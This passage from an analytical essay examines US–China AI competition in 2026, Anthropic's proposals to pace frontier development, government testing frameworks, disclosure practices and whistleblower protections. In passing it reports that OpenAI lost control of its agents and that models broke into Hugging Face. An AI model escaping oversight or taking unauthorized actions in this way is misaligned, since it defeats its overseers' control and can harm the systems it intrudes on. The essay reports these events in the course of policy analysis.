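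Taken literally, this implies an enmity of at least 1, since a Chinese victory that makes nothing else matter is as bad as any catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, enmity that high made a risk of over 50% tolerable. But Bessent's later actions suggest he was exaggerating. On 20 September he proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In October he criticized AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

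President Trump agreed to the alert system, a safety measure that wouldn't slow American companies down, when he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was also reluctant to add new guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Leavy (2026), who supported Trump from outside the government, praised his instinct that whoever wins AI wins in an article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That title is less fair to Amodei's plan than it would be to one in which America slowed down alone and indefinitely, because Amodei wanted companies to stop slowing down before China overtook them.

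### What the companies did next

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. He sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

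The signatories could each read the voluntary commitments as supporting their own position. Amodei called them only "a start". David Sacks, who had dismissed the slowdown proposal as regulatory capture, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation didn't conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". On his account, nobody has to choose between safety and speed, a view that suits Nvidia's commercial interests because it sells chips to nearly all the competing companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

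OpenAI's actions were mixed. In the week of Amodei's essay it had postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, but the delay can't have been long, because outside researchers were publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by October. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which might protect it from impatient shareholders. But Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and on the day of the Accord it launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent.

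Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. The speed limits would directly restrict a company's work in its own laboratory, which the testing rules he proposed in June would have done only indirectly.

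He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop".

Read literally, this promise doesn't depend on what China does, so Amodei's enmity must be below 1. Arthur Compton took a similar position on the atomic bomb and Nazi rule. But Amodei didn't give a number, and "possible to build AI safely" is an easy condition to meet, because someone who thought there was a 30% chance of catastrophe could still believe safe AI was possible. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite putting the chance of extinction above 10%.

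Amodei avoids giving a number because he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that careful developers and governments can reduce the risk. That is true, but a company could still state the highest risk it would accept after taking all its precautions.

### Does China limit Amodei's caution or help him sell it?

Amodei may sincerely think that fear of China should limit how far American companies slow down, or he may mention China mainly because a government determined to win will listen to nothing else. Comparing the five texts of 2026 helps a little in judging which is true, since China's government is the main rival in all of them.

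| Text | Framing | Main dangers | Position on rules and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Mostly democratic-bloc | AI seizing power, repression, biological weapons | Slowing down is impossible; control chip exports |
| May | Democratic-bloc | Repression, Chinese military power, a close race that weakens safety | Build a lead of 12–24 months |
| June | Democratic-bloc and shared-human | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, repression | Make testing mandatory and let the government block releases |
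| September | Democratic-bloc and shared-human | Self-improving AI, swarms of agents, Chinese military domination | Slow down by no more than the lead |
| November | Democratic-bloc and shared-human | Loss of control, misuse, authoritarian states building AI first | Pass laws that include speed limits, but don't pause |

Amodei became much more willing to slow down while his description of the rival barely changed, so democratic-bloc framing didn't determine his position. He explained the change by pointing to AI itself, which he had come to see as more dangerous and faster-moving. In the earlier calculation, researcher B continues at a project risk of 10% because B's ceiling is 14%. If B came to think the risk was 20%, B would want to stop, even with the same tolerance for risk. Amodei's change looks similar, although he chose to slow down rather than stop.

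Some of Amodei's wording looks like an effort to persuade Washington. In the September essay he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead and promised that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice America's lead. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so he had good reason to show that he wasn't asking America to fall behind.

But the limit also weakens his own plan. It reduces the time that American companies can gain by themselves, and the demand for chip controls angers the government whose cooperation he wants in the third step. Anthropic was asking for chip controls in early 2025, well before it proposed any slowdown. If Amodei only wanted to persuade, he would probably have chosen an argument that did less harm to his plan. It is more likely that he believes in the limit and also knows that it is useful in Washington.

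A change in the lead would be a better test. If Chinese models caught up and Amodei withdrew his support for slowing down, competition with China would clearly be limiting his caution. If he still asked for the same slowdown but described it differently, the limit was probably rhetorical. Neither result would tell us much about Anthropic's researchers, some of whom may support slowing down for everyone's sake and ignore what he says about China.

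### An undefined lead, a convenient motive and a self-made race

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects to limiting a slowdown to "the amount of the lead" because leading in AI could mean several things. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, better drones or AI in more factories. The slowdown would then have no definite length, and American officials could always find some measure on which China was ahead and use it to argue that there was no room to slow down at all.

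In May, Anthropic partly explained what it means to lead in AI. It disliked the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. It listed four areas of competition, including how widely each country uses AI, and considered the ability of the best models the most important. By that measure, the lead is roughly the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Nobody can measure this precisely, and an error of three months matters a lot when the whole lead may be six.

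Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming it would obey China. This is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run alignment risks too. The weaker part of that passage is Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, since his essay was prompted partly by OpenAI losing control of its agents.

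Self-interest is a more obvious objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

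Self-interest can't easily explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since their companies would have been left behind Anthropic. AI stocks also fell after the essay, so it wasn't obviously good for a company about to sell shares. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though that is the company's own account. His November proposal for legislation answers Karpf better, because it would put someone other than Anthropic in charge of the limits.

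The hardest objection to answer is that the people who describe the race are also creating it. A writer for AI Impacts notes that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all warn of a huge danger, yet seem to feel powerless to stop racing. The writer asks why the four couldn't agree on a pause and work out how to check that everyone complied, and suggests that they could contact China's leader themselves.

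Bauschard adds that a large American lead could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to building AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before those companies succeeded. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to deter aggression. Both effects are possible, but Anthropic's May paper doesn't discuss the danger Bauschard describes.

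Amodei answers AI Impacts in his second step, where he says that some kinds of coordination between companies need government support. Competitors who privately agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. But the companies could jointly and publicly ask for an exemption, which would be a much stronger sign of sincerity than four separate endorsements. They have less influence over Xi, who has no reason to accept limits from executives lobbying to keep chips away from his country.

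The two governments have made some progress without them. In November Bessent announced a dialogue with China on testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control, and reporting serious incidents through a direct channel. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The US had also left chip controls out of its proposal for incident alerts. The two governments could therefore agree to report accidents to each other without slowing development or changing chip controls.

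## What developers and governments disclose when AI is a national asset

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The next month, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and the White House refused to release its rules for testing American models. A government can reasonably share warnings while guarding its technology, because knowing that a model is dangerous doesn't enable a rival to build it.

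### Publishing the danger but not the model

Someone who sees AI as a national asset can find reasons both to hide and to release each of these:

| What a developer could release | Reason to hide it | Reason to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A rival could run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards | People abroad start to depend on the country's technology |
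| Methods for building the model | A rival could catch up sooner | Scientists at home can build on them |
| Safety test results | They may show people how to misuse the model | Officials and customers learn what to guard against |
| Accidents | They may expose weaknesses to attackers | Other developers can avoid repeating them |

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but published what its tests had found. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model discovered thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working exploits, in some cases for under $50 a run. Software makers could act on the warning without most attackers having access to the model.

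Publishing a danger can still help a rival by showing what is possible. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Some test results also contain secrets because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, testing whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information. They think rivals can more safely cooperate on shared protocols and ways to verify agreements. An official might therefore insist on being told that a model had failed a weapons test without wanting the questions published.

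### Three out of 13

Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers in Anthropic's May count had published any safety results, and none had published test results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

The count is only a rough guide. In its text, Anthropic doesn't name the 13 companies or explain who counted them, and it was arguing for tighter controls on China. The count also gives a single table of scores the same weight as a hundred-page report. It is probably out of date too, since several Chinese companies have recently published or commissioned safety tests.

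The *AI Safety Index* offers a more recent comparison, though of quality instead of numbers. Seven experts, one of them Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026:

| Company | Country | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US | C+ | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | US | D− | D |
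| Z.ai | China | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | D− |

Three American companies share far more than the rest, but Meta and xAI score about the same as the Chinese companies. The information-sharing grade also measures more than openness about danger. Only two of its ten indicators concern risks and incidents, while five concern voluntary commitments, including whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

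Chinese law could explain part of the difference. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess many public AI services and register them with regulators before launch, so officials may hold results that the public never sees. State-affiliated testers also withhold some results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which a government think tank found high risks in Chinese models but removed the models' names from most of the results. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports, however, that in November 2025 the think tank published full results for 15 open-source coding models.

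Resources probably matter too, since people in the industry told Asia Society that American chip restrictions left them less computing power for testing. Some companies may also not be in the habit of publishing safety results, because customers rarely ask for them. Carnegie Endowment reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was missing from the second round. By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too.

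The fact that Chinese developers publish little is poor evidence that national purpose makes them secretive. Mistral isn't subject to Chinese law or American chip restrictions, yet it scores as badly as DeepSeek on disclosure, although it also presents itself as a home-grown champion. State backing doesn't rule out openness, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks and its own test results.

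Published safety commitments can also be hard to verify, and developers can weaken them later. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update*, which summarizes an international report on AI safety, says 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025 but that outsiders can't easily verify whether they follow them. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Reviewers were able to notice these changes because the promises had been published.

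### Giving the weights away

Many Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of their best models, which suggests that national purpose doesn't always lead to secrecy, even where one would most expect it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials in Beijing didn't consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

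They have national reasons to allow open release, which has put Chinese models into workflows around the world and may improve their users' opinion of China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release helps China's chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The companies also benefit, so open release can't show whether a developer cares more about the country or about finding customers.

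In May, Anthropic thought that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves. The evidence since then is mixed. Regulators were considering limits on foreign access in July, and the October proposals would regulate how companies transfer some AI technologies abroad. But according to AsiaOne, the proposals would exempt technology already public through open releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

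Within a week, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had also registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

The proposed controls are strictest for cyber tools. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. But they would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. This distinction makes some sense for safety, because a company can block a customer who misuses its service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It also suits a government that wants Chinese AI to spread while keeping control of the underlying technology.

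Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders investigate how dangerous it is, though the release itself doesn't show this. Anthropic cites an independent assessment that found that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than American models. Researchers often need a company's cooperation to examine a closed model as thoroughly. But anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards. Of everything a developer can release, weights are the most likely to make a catastrophe possible, so greater openness in China doesn't necessarily indicate lower risk tolerance.

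### What Washington sees first

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But it also created a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the director of the National Security Agency will decide whether a model falls under the framework, based on classified tests of its cyber abilities. The European Union, by contrast, publishes the criteria it uses to sort AI systems by risk.

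Competition with China was both a reason for these reviews and an argument against them. Lawfare, a legal website, writes that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May with hours to go, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. The loudest public objection was that reviews would slow American developers. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Competition with China may therefore have cut the maximum review time by two-thirds, although critics also feared that voluntary reviews would turn into a licensing system.

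Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, repeats a report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. That body had earlier published the unflattering tests of DeepSeek that Anthropic cites.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the models returned on 1 July.

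The government gave national security as its reason for the restriction. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon and weren't seriously worried about the model. If that suspicion is right, officials can use a national mission to justify a restriction even when their tolerance for catastrophic risk hasn't changed.

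OpenAI then agreed, under government pressure, to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organizations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it does not believe this "should become the long-term default". RANE warns that such limits could hand Chinese developers a victory, so competition with China is again an argument for faster release.

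### The seven-page framework

Officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework around 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn its details, not researchers, allied governments or other companies.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Protect Democracy later narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, the names of the "trusted partners", and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

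The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement they made in September. In a letter dated 30 October, they withheld all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page framework, which broadly cover classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal discussion.

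Secrecy may be justified for the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about the legal authority or the list of participants is harder to justify, because neither would obviously help anyone build or misuse a model. The order's tests concern cyber abilities, so the public can't tell whether the framework covers loss of control.

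### What California and New York require

Some state laws, by contrast, require developers to disclose more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

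New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days.

Even under these laws, accident reports go to officials first. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office is to publish only an anonymized annual summary. Developers may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or national security.

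California's law protects staff more than New York's does. A frontier developer can't punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, although the state's general employment law protects workers who report serious dangers to public safety.

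Congress could weaken such requirements. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote in June about a bipartisan draft that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### What employees are free to reveal

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former staff from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated.

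The letter's signers asked companies to provide an anonymous way to warn boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The letter presented AI's benefits and dangers as shared by all humanity and did not mention China. Its signers blamed weak oversight on companies' financial incentives.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. That made 6 of the 13 signers anonymous (46%), compared with 24% of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day two years later. The numbers are small, but one would expect this difference if staff find it safer to sign a letter that their employer supports.

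SB 53 has since met some of the 2024 signers' requests, but employees at some companies still have reason to keep quiet. The *AI Safety Index* criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or Alibaba.

Companies also restrict what researchers publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish AI research and was holding back some strategically important papers for six months to protect its competitive edge. Researchers in the 2025 interviews also described competition as a motive for secrecy. Commercial rivalry can therefore make researchers less open even without appeals to national interest.

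There is less direct evidence of national restrictions on researchers. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes a critic of the June order who objected that most AI company staff have no security clearance and so can't learn how the classified parts of the review system work. If that is right, a safety researcher might not know what the government tested in the researcher's own model or whether the tests were good enough, and so be as poorly informed as many atomic scientists were.

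Chinese officials have tried to prevent leaks by controlling people as well as technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, citing Reuters, reports that officials more recently discussed making it a national-security offence to leak proprietary AI technology. If that technology were defined broadly, the offence could deter people from revealing a failed safety test.

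A national motive can also make a researcher speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that in 2023 he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that he later sent it to some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for an alleged leak and said his security concerns weren't the reason.

### More for officials, less from them

The American record from 2026 doesn't show a general retreat from disclosure. All five American companies in the *AI Safety Index* had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. OpenAI told the public about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has since revealed another hacking incident, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* links to as "the fourth of its kind". (Nobody outside the companies knows how many accidents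 they have kept quiet.)

The government's role changed most. It got earlier access to models, reportedly stopped publishing its own assessments of them, and kept its testing rules secret. Disclosure of the government's own test results moved from the public to the state, while companies mostly reported their results to officials in addition to what they were already publishing.

China's public had less disclosure to lose, since regulators and state-affiliated testers already published less than they knew. But independent testing has grown there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that its platform for monitoring frontier models had found a severalfold rise in its risk indices, with several models crossing a key threshold.

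National-security reasoning probably contributed to the secrecy in both countries, but even a government without rivals would want to hide instructions for breaking into computers. Officials' decisions also don't show that researchers have become less willing to disclose dangers. The redactions that SB 53 allows could eventually provide better evidence, because developers generally have to describe and justify what they remove. If developers began citing national security more often to redact results about loss of control, which are of little use to an attacker, they would be using the national mission to justify hiding information that the public needs to judge the risk.
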